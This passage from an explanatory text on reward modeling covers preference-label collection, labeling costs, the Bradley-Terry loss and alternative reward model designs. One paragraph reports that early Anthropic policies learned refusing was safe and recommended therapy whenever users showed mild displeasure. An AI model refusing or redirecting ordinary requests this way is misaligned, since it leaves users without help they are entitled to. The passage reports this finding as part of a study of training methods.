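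OpenAI's written instructions to labelers changed during the project. When labelers compared responses to train the reward model, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. When they evaluated the finished policy, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. A labeler choosing between C, which is accurate but full of jargon, and D, which is fluent but false, could reasonably pick D under the first instructions and C under the second.

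The evaluation instructions also gave rules for conflicts between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. If the subject wasn't high-stakes, labelers were to prefer a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless. When two responses were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, labelers were to prefer the one less likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell.

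### Anthropic: live conversations

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the same person wrote the prompts and judged the responses. A worker wrote a message to the model, saw two responses, picked one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers knew what they had meant to ask, but the prompts reflected the interests of a small group. At an early stage, about 20 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, supplied about 80% of the data.

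Anthropic selected workers by spot-checking their writing, on the theory that people who held interesting conversations would also judge responses well. It didn't filter them by the quality of their labels, and they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. It also gave them little instruction, letting them decide what "helpful" meant apart from telling them that lying isn't helpful. It didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

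Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response. Anthropic discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and treated the rest equally.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons through two separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for assistance and picked the better response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the *more harmful* response, and Anthropic reversed these choices for training. This let workers explore how badly the model could behave, but it also moved conversations toward worse and worse responses, so the data contained few good answers to harmful requests after the first turn. Early policies learned that refusing was safe, and some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues advise others to have workers pick the better response in both tasks.

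The comparisons came in three tranches, almost entirely from models with 52 billion parameters:

| Tranche | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to behave as if its prompt contained examples of a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, usually with a reward model choosing from 16 samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
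| Online | Policies trained on the feedback so far, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

### HelpSteer3: specialists and written reasons

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger NVIDIA dataset with 40,476 pairs. It covers general requests (46%), code (22%), languages other than English (20%), and science and mathematics (12%). The prompts came from ShareGPT and WildChat, another collection of real conversations. Seventeen models wrote the responses, and the two responses in each pair came from different models.

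More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions labeled the data. Science labelers needed a relevant degree, code labelers needed software engineering experience, and labelers for other languages had to be fluent in them. Three to five people judged each pair on the same six-step scale as before, and each wrote one or two sentences explaining the choice. They could search the web to check facts but couldn't use language models.

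Before comparing two responses, labelers rated each for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. Code labelers also checked whether programs had enough comments and followed established style guides, so a reward model trained on this dataset will probably favor well-commented code. Labelers had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, unsafe content and anything that needed information from after July 2024, so developers who want reliable scores on those subjects need other data.

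Scale AI's labelers, who handled everything except the multilingual prompts, mostly called one response "better". Translated managed the labelers for the multilingual prompts, and their labels clustered around no overall preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labelers to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. Either way, "slightly better" may not mean the same thing in both parts of the dataset.

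The written reasons let other researchers see why a response won, but they have been less useful as training data. HelpSteer2-Preference trained one model to write out the reason before giving its verdict and another on the verdicts alone. The first picked the better response in 88.1% of test pairs, compared with 90.0% for the second.

### Why comparisons go stale

A reward model learns to distinguish between the kinds of response it was trained on. As the policy improves, its responses become less like those, and the differences that matter change. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 show this shift. In HelpSteer, whose responses came from a single 43-billion-parameter model, helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with coherence ratings and 0.85 with correctness ratings. In HelpSteer2, where nearly all responses were coherent, the correlations were 0.50 for coherence and 0.94 for correctness.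 A reward model could do fairly well on the older data by detecting incoherent text, but on the newer data it must detect errors. The prompts also changed between the datasets, so better models may not account for the whole shift.

Developers usually keep collecting comparisons *on-policy*, using responses from the policy they are currently training, and add them to the old ones. When Anthropic did this, its final reward model scored the preferred response higher in 74% of held-out pairs from the base tranche, 70% from the rejection-sampling tranche and 67% from the online tranche. Good responses are harder to tell apart, which is a reason to collect more labels on them.

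Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh data helped beyond simply adding more comparisons. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 base comparisons and another on the same total, with about 15,000 from each tranche. They then used each reward model to train a policy, with the same settings. Workers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data. The mixture was both more varied and more recent, so the test doesn't separate the effects of variety and recency.

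Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike, so with on-policy collection, the responses that labelers compare differ less over time. Anthropic partly countered this by serving several versions of the policy at once.

Old public datasets also lose value for other developers. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter base model on different datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. Training on Anthropic's 2022 data gave 73.9% accuracy, and training on HelpSteer2, which has about a tenth as many pairs, gave 88.8%. HelpSteer2 was also labeled more carefully and used ratings instead of choices, so age is only one possible cause of the difference.

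### Labels from AI models

A language model can label comparisons in place of a person, which makes frequent relabeling much cheaper. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) traces the idea to another 2022 paper from Anthropic, which used a model's labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. The model receives instructions, a prompt and two responses. A widely used version of the instructions, which Lambert reprints, tells the model to weigh qualities such as accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the responses, explain its view, and finish with a choice or a tie. Length may still affect the model's choice despite the instruction to ignore it.

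Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared human and AI labels while building Skywork AI's dataset of 40 million preference pairs. They began with a reward model trained on a small seed set, then added public pairs that either language models or people had checked. Checks by language models raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while checks by people raised it by 2.3. When the language models first saw similar pairs with human labels, the gain from their checks grew by 0.9 points.

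The people in this experiment had help, and a second experiment shows how much that mattered:

| What the human labelers had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

Labels from unaided people barely improved the reward model. The gain was 0.4 points, smaller than the differences of up to 0.6 points between the three sets of pairs before labeling. Most of the benefit came from giving people tools and clear criteria.

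Liu and colleagues relabeled pairs that people had already checked, then measured how well the new labels agreed with the original ones. They separated pairs with a fairly objective answer from more subjective ones.

| Who relabeled the pairs | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
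| The same, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

Language models alone scored 6 points below unaided people on objective pairs and 13 points below them on subjective ones. The results for guided models look excellent but may overstate how well the method works, because the people who made the original labels had also used language models.

Other evidence favors human experts, at least over the models of the time. *MM-RLHF* (2025) found that GPT-4o was much worse than they were at comparing responses to questions that involve images. Wang and colleagues point out that leading AI companies still hired specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models, though they concede that GPT-4's labels were better than careless human ones. Current models are much stronger and can search the web, so they are probably better at finding factual errors. On questions of taste, human opinion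 is the standard, and a more capable model may not predict it better.

More data doesn't make up for poor labels. In an early version of the Skywork project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. The final pipeline discarded 14 million of the 40 million pairs. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in discarded pairs and added them back, the average score of their best reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were backwards.

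### Pairs built by rule

For some prompts, a program can supply the label. In mathematics, developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, much as Askell and colleagues paired code that passed its tests with code that failed.

Lambert's lecture describes a similar method for instruction following. In one example, the prompt is "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." The policy answers once with the second sentence included and once without it. A program confirms that the first response has no capital letters and that the second has some. The first then becomes the chosen response for the full prompt. No person has to label the pair, and if the program is right, the label is always correct about the constraint. Lambert reports that in such narrow areas these pairs can work better than pairs chosen for general quality.

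The label covers only what the program checks. If the blue-sky prompt ended with "in exactly two sentences", D would satisfy it, but A and B would not, because they have three sentences each. A pair built from this rule would teach the reward model to prefer D's false explanation to a true one. The method works best when the two responses are similar in other respects and the dataset also contains ordinary comparisons. Otherwise, a reward model might learn that lowercase text is good even when nobody asked for it.

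### What labels cost

Few developers publish what they pay for comparisons, so some of the available prices come from simpler tasks, such as labeling hate speech in TikTok comments (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026) and labeling opinions in text (*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, 2026).

| Source | Task | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | One training example | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.001 to $0.01 |
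| Liu and colleagues | One preference pair | $0.10 to $0.70 | Often 10 to 100 times cheaper |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | One hate-speech label | $0.083 | $0.001 (GPT-5.2) |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | One sentiment example | £0.41 for three labels | $0.0025 (self-hosted) to $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

The last row shows that AI labels can cost almost as much as crowdworkers' labels when an expensive model reasons at length about every example.

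A usable comparison also costs more than a single human label. NVIDIA kept three annotations for each response in HelpSteer2 and excluded about half of all annotations, so each response needed about six. At $0.50 each, that would be $3 per response. Lambert says a typical contract with a labeling company costs about $500,000, and that the buyer throws away much of the first batches while the two sides settle on instructions.

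Skywork's labelers took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. A team of fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. For planning, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for one from a guided language model. A budget of $50,000 would buy either 100,000 human labels or both 50,000 human labels and 500,000 AI labels. They suggest splitting the budget between the two, since much of the AI labels' quality depends on human examples.

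## Fitting scores to comparisons

A comparison records which response won, but usually not by how much. To turn these records into scores, engineers need an assumption about how scores lead to choices. Most reward models use the assumption Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley-Terry model

In the original form, every item has a positive strength $p$, and its chance of winning is its share of the two items' combined strength:

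$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2}.$$

Here $\succ$ means "beats". A response with strength 3 beats a response with strength 1 three times out of four. A network's output can be negative, so engineers write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_1}$ gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

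The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The score gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, $\ln \frac{P}{1-P}$.

| Score gap | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the higher-scoring response wins | 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 99.3% |

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every response has a fixed true score. Each labeler adds a personal bias to each of the two scores and picks the response with the higher total. Across labelers, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which resembles the bell curve of a normal distribution but has slightly heavier tails. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is a model that the psychologist Louis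 Thurstone published in 1927.

### The loss and its gradient

To fit the scores, engineers look for the ones that make the observed labels most probable. They multiply the probabilities of all the labels, take the logarithm to turn the product into a sum, and reverse the sign so that lower is better. For one comparison with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r).$$

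As Lambert notes, papers use both forms. Askell and colleagues used the one on the right in their preference modeling experiments.

Training changes the network's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, which is the opposite of the gradient:

$$\nabla L = -\left(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\right)\left[\nabla r(x, y_c) - \nabla r(x, y_r)\right].$$

The term in square brackets gives the direction that raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor in front scales the update and equals the probability the reward model assigned to the rejected response being preferred. This factor is 0.12 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points higher, 0.5 if the scores are equal, and 0.88 if it scores the chosen response 2 points lower.

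Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the reward model gets wrong. This is efficient when the labels are right, but it also gives mistaken labels a lot of influence. Once a reward model has learned to score A far above D, a mistaken label in favor of D changes the scores much more than another correct label would.

### The four responses with numbers

Suppose labelers compare A, the clear explanation of the blue sky, with C, the jargon-filled one, four times and prefer A three times. The three wins push the gap $\Delta$ up with a total force of $3(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$, and the one loss pushes it down with a force of $\sigma(\Delta)$. These forces balance when $\sigma(\Delta) = 3/4$, so the best gap is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

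At this gap, the average loss is 0.56. It would be 0.69 with equal scores and 0.80 with a gap of 3. An overconfident reward model can therefore have a higher loss than one that gives both responses the same score.

Suppose C beats D, the false mirror story, in nine of ten judgments. The best-fitting score gap is $\ln 9 = 2.20$. Nobody has compared A with D, but the gaps between A and C and between C and D add up to 3.30, so the model predicts that A would win 96% of the time. Multiplying the odds, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, gives the same result, 27 to 1. Thurstone's model would predict 97.5%, so the choice of curve matters little here.

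The prediction could still be wrong. If labelers then compared A with D and A won only eight of ten, no set of scores would match all three results. The best-fitting scores would predict win rates of 58% for A over C (75% observed), 83% for C over D (90% observed) and 87% for A over D (80% observed). A single score per response can't represent labelers who reject C for its jargon but are fairly tolerant of D's false claim.

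If responses A and B are equally good, labelers who compare them many times should split evenly, and the loss over all their choices is lowest when the two scores are equal. But if the pair is labeled only once and the labeler is forced to choose, a choice of A gives a loss of 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when A's score is higher by 1, and 0.007 when it is higher by 5. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training on this pair alone would push the scores apart indefinitely. In a large dataset, opposite choices on similar pairs mostly cancel this effect.

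### What a score does not mean

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt, so a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. For example, an engineer could add 5 to the score of every response about the blue sky and subtract 3 from the score of every poem about a goldfish. So if an explanation of the blue sky scores 2 and a goldfish poem scores 1, that doesn't mean the explanation is better.

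A real network shares parameters across prompts, so it can't fit a separate offset for each one. Its scores still contain some offset for each prompt, and the labels provide no check on it, so a single cutoff across prompts is unreliable for filtering data.

The size of the gaps does matter, because it determines the predicted win rates. Doubling every score would widen the gap between A and C from 1.10 to 2.20 and raise the predicted win rate from 75% to 90%. But a wide gap can mean either that one response is much better or that labelers agree unusually well about a small difference.

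Liu, Shi and Sun point out that engineers have to either impose a normalization or treat the scores as only relative. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores by a constant so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ouyang and colleagues did the same before starting reinforcement learning, so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. A score of 0 then roughly means the average for human writing, but one constant can't correct offsets that differ between prompts.

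Some reinforcement learning methods remove those as well. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and compares them only with one another. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, use it with the standardized score

$$\frac{r(x, y_i) - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score of the group and $s$ is its standard deviation. If D scores 0, the other scores in the worked example are 2.20 for C and 3.30 for both A and B. Standardizing gives 0.82 for A and B, 0 for C and −1.63 for D. Any offset for the prompt disappears. The drawback is that division by $s$ also magnifies trivial differences. In a group of two responses with scores of 3.30 and 3.31, the standardized scores would be −1 and 1, exactly as if the gap had been 3.

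Comparing responses to different prompts would also fix the offsets. Sun and colleagues tested this with 40,000 comparisons, using an existing reward model with added noise in place of human labelers. Training on pairs from different prompts produced better reward models than training on pairs from the same prompt. The researchers attribute this to responses to different prompts differing more in quality, which makes labels more reliable. The benefit was largest when responses to the same prompt were close in quality, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst.

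It's unclear whether this would work with people. A reward model can score an explanation and a poem and subtract one score from the other, but a person would first have to decide what it means for one to be better. The scores in the experiment may also have contained arbitrary offsets.

### Learning from pairs judged only once

Bradley and Terry designed their method for items that compete many times, as language models do on public chatbot leaderboards. Sun and colleagues cite a leaderboard with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, in which each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. Reliable estimates for $N$ items require at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. A reward model's training data typically contain $N$ responses but only $N/2$ comparisons, because each response appears once. If each response's score were fitted separately, the best fit would put each winner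 infinitely far above its loser, and a new response would have no score.

The solution is to calculate scores from features that responses share. Sports analysts do something similar when they predict a new team's strength from its players and budget. In a reward model, the features are the numbers with which the language model represents the prompt and response. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. If $\phi(x, y)$ is this list of features and $\eta$ is a list of weights, the score is $\eta^\top \phi(x, y)$ and the gap is

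$$\Delta = \eta^\top\left[\phi(x, y_c) - \phi(x, y_r)\right].$$

With fixed features, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences between winning and losing responses. Suppose A beats C once, and a plain explanation of tides beats a technical one once. Neither result is reliable alone, but both raise the weights on the features that distinguish plain language from jargon in answers to children. A plain explanation of rainbows will then score well even though no labeler has seen it.

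Sun and colleagues prove that if the true score is a smooth enough function of the features, a suitable network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The differences between its scores also approach the true differences.

The theorem is little help in estimating how many comparisons a real project needs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its error bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-k/(k+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of features and $k$ depends mainly on how smooth the true score is. With $k = 4$ and 4,096 features, doubling the data would shrink the bound by less than 0.1%. Reward models improve much faster than that in practice, presumably because pretraining has arranged the features so that a few directions account for most of what labelers care about.

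The proof also shows why large gaps are hard to measure. An error of one percentage point in the predicted win rate corresponds to an error in the gap of about 0.04 near a win rate of 50%, 0.3 near 96%, and 1 near 99%. Comparisons between responses of similar quality therefore determine gaps more precisely, even though their labels are noisier.

### When the right order is enough

In best-of-N, only the order of the scores matters, so doubling or cubing all of them leads to the same choice. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model therefore doesn't need accurate preference probabilities, which are harder to learn than the order.

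A simpler method ignores the pairing. It treats each winning response as a positive example and each losing response as a negative one, and trains a standard classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's log odds serve as the score. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, classifiers generally matched or beat Bradley-Terry reward models at choosing the best of 500 responses. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, a level of accuracy that human preference data rarely reach.

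These were small models trained on fixed features, with labels from another reward model, so the result may not hold when engineers train a whole language model. The classifier also loses information about the other response in each comparison, so a mediocre response counts as a positive example if it was paired with a terrible one.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. The policy that maximizes this objective weights each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1 and the reference policy gives A and C equal probability, a score gap of 1.10 makes A about three times as probable as C. Doubling the scores keeps their order but makes A about nine times as probable.

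### The network and its starting point

In a reward model, a small scoring layer replaces the layer that assigns a number to every token in a language model's vocabulary. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the new layer has only about 4,000 weights. The same network scores the prompt with the chosen response and then the prompt with the rejected one. The training program computes the loss from the difference between the two scores and usually updates the whole network along with the new layer.

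Stiennon and colleagues started from their supervised summarization model and initialized the new layer with random weights. Ouyang and colleagues also started from a fine-tuned model. They used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because this saved computation and training the largest reward models could be unstable.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared starting models more systematically in *RewardBench 2*. They trained 120 reward models and tested them on a benchmark where the model usually has to pick the one good response out of four. The table shows the best result for each starting model when trained on the same mixture of about 350,000 comparisons.

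| Starting model | Average score | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 61.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 68.2 | 57.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1 | 69.9 |

The first five rows all derive from the same pretrained model, so the differences between them come mostly from later training. Tülu's stages after supervised fine-tuning added little. Qwen's strength in mathematics carried over to its reward model, which scored higher on the mathematics part of the test than a reward model ten times its size.

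### Ranked lists and repeated passes

Ouyang and colleagues first split labelers' rankings into pairwise comparisons and shuffled all the comparisons together. The reward model overfitted after a single pass over this data, meaning it fitted the training labels closely but predicted new ones less accurately.

In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters these pairs through the dataset, so one pass can update the network on the same response eight separate times. This is similar to making several passes over a smaller dataset, and the network can learn to recognize a particular text as a winner without learning what makes it good.

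The solution was to keep all the pairs from one ranking together and average their losses into a single update:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(c,\, r)} \log \sigma\left(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\right).$$

The sum covers all $\binom{K}{2}$ winner-loser pairs among the $K$ responses. The network now processes each response once per pass, so nine responses take nine evaluations instead of the 72 needed to process the 36 pairs separately. Ouyang and colleagues report that the overfitting stopped and that accuracy on held-out comparisons improved greatly. Lambert adds that averaging keeps long rankings from dominating. Without it, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

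One pass became standard partly because of experiences like this, and Lambert still describes it as the most common practice. Malik and colleagues tried one, two and three passes. They list the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and data, and eight of these were trained with two passes. This is good evidence that a second pass is often harmless and sometimes useful, but it doesn't establish that two passes are better on average, because the list includes only the best models from a search over several settings.

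The right number of passes probably depends on the data. WorldPM used a single pass over 15 million pairs, but at least two when fine-tuning on datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 pairs, and kept the fine-tuned version with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. Checking held-out loss is safer than following a fixed rule, because the loss on training pairs can keep falling while the reward model is only becoming overconfident.

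### Ties, strength and full rankings

**Ties.** The basic model has no place for a label that says two responses are equally good. A common extension, which the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published in 1967, adds a threshold $t$. With $\Delta = r_1 - r_2$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\Delta - t), \qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \sigma(-\Delta - t),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If $t = 1$, labelers comparing A with B would call a tie 46% of the time and pick each response 27% of the time. The probability of a tie is highest when the scores are equal, so a tie label pulls them together, which no forced choice can do.

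*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) proves that ignoring ties can bias the measured strength of preferences, even with perfect knowledge of the prompts and responses. For example, suppose the true gap between C and D is 2.20 and $t$ is 1. Labelers will pick C 77% of the time, D 4% of the time, and neither 19% of the time. If engineers discard the ties and fit the basic model, they will estimate the gap at about 3.0. If they instead make labelers choose, and those who would have picked neither choose at random, the estimate will be about 1.9. In the paper's experiments, training with the tie model gave better results than training with the basic model on data that included ties, but the labels came from language models.

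**Strength of preference.** Most developers keep only the direction of a graded preference, but Meta's Llama 2 also used the strength, as a margin $m$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\right).$$

In Lambert's example, a response rated 5 beats one rated 2, so the margin is 3. If the current gap between their scores is 1.10, adding the margin raises the push from 0.25 to 0.87, and training continues until the gap is much wider. The gap then no longer equals the log odds of winning. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits at larger scale.

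**Full rankings.** The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If the responses are numbered from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

With two responses, the Plackett-Luce model is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. In the worked example, the strengths of A, C and D are 27, 9 and 1, so the probability that a labeler ranks them in that order is $\frac{27}{37} \times \frac{9}{10}$, or 66%. Lambert says Starling, an early family of open chat models, used the Plackett-Luce loss.

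The model's assumption about how an extra option affects the others is questionable. The model predicts that labelers would put C first 24% of the time without B, but only 14% of the time once B, which also has a strength of 27, is added. But B is nearly a paraphrase of A, so a labeler who likes technical explanations would probably still put C first, and B would take its first places almost entirely from A.

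### More data and larger models

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues made the first measurements of how data and model size affect the accuracy of language reward models, using summarization. They trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Disagreement among labelers limits how high accuracy can rise.

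Larger models still do better. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, going from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to the 70B version added 3.3 points, or about one point per doubling in size. But better data can matter more. Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs left after filtering the Skywork data. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher average score across seven benchmarks than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench 2, their best 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.1, compared with 76.1 for the 70-billion-parameter model that Malik and colleagues trained.

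Scale doesn't improve every kind of judgment equally. For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues collected 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and took the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and measured the loss on three kinds of test:

- **Spotting flawed responses.** These tests contain well-written responses that are wrong, incomplete or off-topic, much like D. Models of all sizes improved steadily with more data.
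- **Recognizing correct answers.** On tests of code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, the smallest model did not improve on any. The middle one improved on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all of them.
- **Matching subjective preferences.** More data did not help at any size, and the largest model was no better than the middle one.

Wang and colleagues suspect that part of the third result comes from style. Their models rewarded long answers less as training went on, while some of the judges in the tests favored long answers. After a correction for length and formatting, the largest model beat the middle one on most of these tests, but more data still brought no improvement. The people who voted on technical questions may have different preferences from the people and models that labeled the tests.

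A reward model can also be trained on forum data first and then on ordinary comparisons. The next table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy without and with that first stage, again corrected for style.

| Comparisons used afterward | Correct mathematics | Flawed responses | Chatbot users' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (HelpSteer2) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 83.1 → 89.8 | 64.8 → 66.7 |
| 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | 72.8 → 78.2 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 65.1 → 66.9 |
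| 800,000 (RLHFlow) | 79.4 → 83.0 | 87.9 → 87.5 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

The first stage helped most when few comparisons were available. With it, a reward model trained on 7,000 careful comparisons was better at spotting flawed responses than one trained on 800,000 others, though not better at mathematics or at predicting votes.

Accuracy on fixed pairs is only an indirect measure of how much a reward model improves a policy's responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured the improvement directly, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. The large model labeled 600 to 300,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then selected responses with the smaller models and scored them with the large one. A curve based on the square root of a logarithm fitted the gains well across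 model sizes, levels of label noise and optimization methods. Such a curve keeps rising, but each doubling of its input adds less than the one before.

It can help to use a reward model larger than the policy it trains. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used generative reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train a 4-billion-parameter policy. The largest produced the best policy among the reward models that gave a verdict without first reasoning in writing, but the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one among those that reasoned first.

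## Other ways to build the scoring function

A standard reward model takes a prompt and one response, returns one number, and learns only from which response was preferred in each comparison. Other designs change the input, the output or the training data.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Main gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Prompt and one response | Ratings on a fixed scale | Scores that can be compared across prompts | Ratings miss small differences |
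| Generative reward model | Prompt and usually two or more responses | Written reasoning and a verdict | Higher accuracy on hard comparisons | Hundreds of tokens per judgment |
| Rubric | Prompt, response and a list of criteria | A result for each criterion and a weighted total | A visible standard | Someone must choose the criteria and weights |
| Direct preference optimization | Prompt and one response | A score implied by the policy's own probabilities | No separate model to train | Often a weaker policy |

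### Predicting ratings

A regression reward model learns to predict the ratings that labelers gave to individual responses. If the labelers rated a response $s_1, \ldots, s_K$ on $K$ attributes and the model predicts $r_1, \ldots, r_K$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_k - s_k)^2.$$

On a scale from 0 to 4, C (the jargon-filled explanation of the blue sky) might get 4 for correctness and 1 for helpfulness, while D (the false mirror story) might get 4 for coherence and 0 for correctness. A single score would hide the difference between these two failures. But to rank the responses, developers still have to decide how much each attribute counts and combine the ratings into one number.

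Researchers long couldn't test regression fairly against the Bradley-Terry method, because no public dataset contained both ratings and comparisons collected for the purpose. The HelpSteer2-Preference labelers supplied both for the same responses. Wang and colleagues used this data to train several reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then tested the models on RewardBench.

| Training method | RewardBench |
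|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then Bradley-Terry with strength as a weight | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

In the fifth row, the researchers multiply the loss by the strength of the preference, $m$, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

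$$L = -m \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

This has the same effect as repeating strongly preferred pairs in the data. It also changes how score gaps relate to win rates. Suppose A, the clear explanation, beats C three times by "much better" and loses once by "slightly better". The best-fitting gap rises from 1.10 to $\ln 9 = 2.20$. A gap of that size normally corresponds to a 90% win rate, but A won only 75% of the time.

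The best pure regression model and the best pure Bradley-Terry model differ by 0.3 points on RewardBench. The benchmark has 2,985 test pairs, so sampling error alone is about half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of each preference.

Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. The researchers trained on helpfulness ratings first and then on comparisons. For the result in the last row, they moved the network's weights further in the direction the second stage had changed them. They tried nearly 30 distances, so part of this final gain may be luck.

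The combined model's scores are harder to interpret than regression scores. Regression scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, and each level has a meaning, such as "mostly helpful" for 3. The combined model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and had no fixed meaning. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering data with a score cutoff and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning.

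### Generative reward models

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgment as text. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version.

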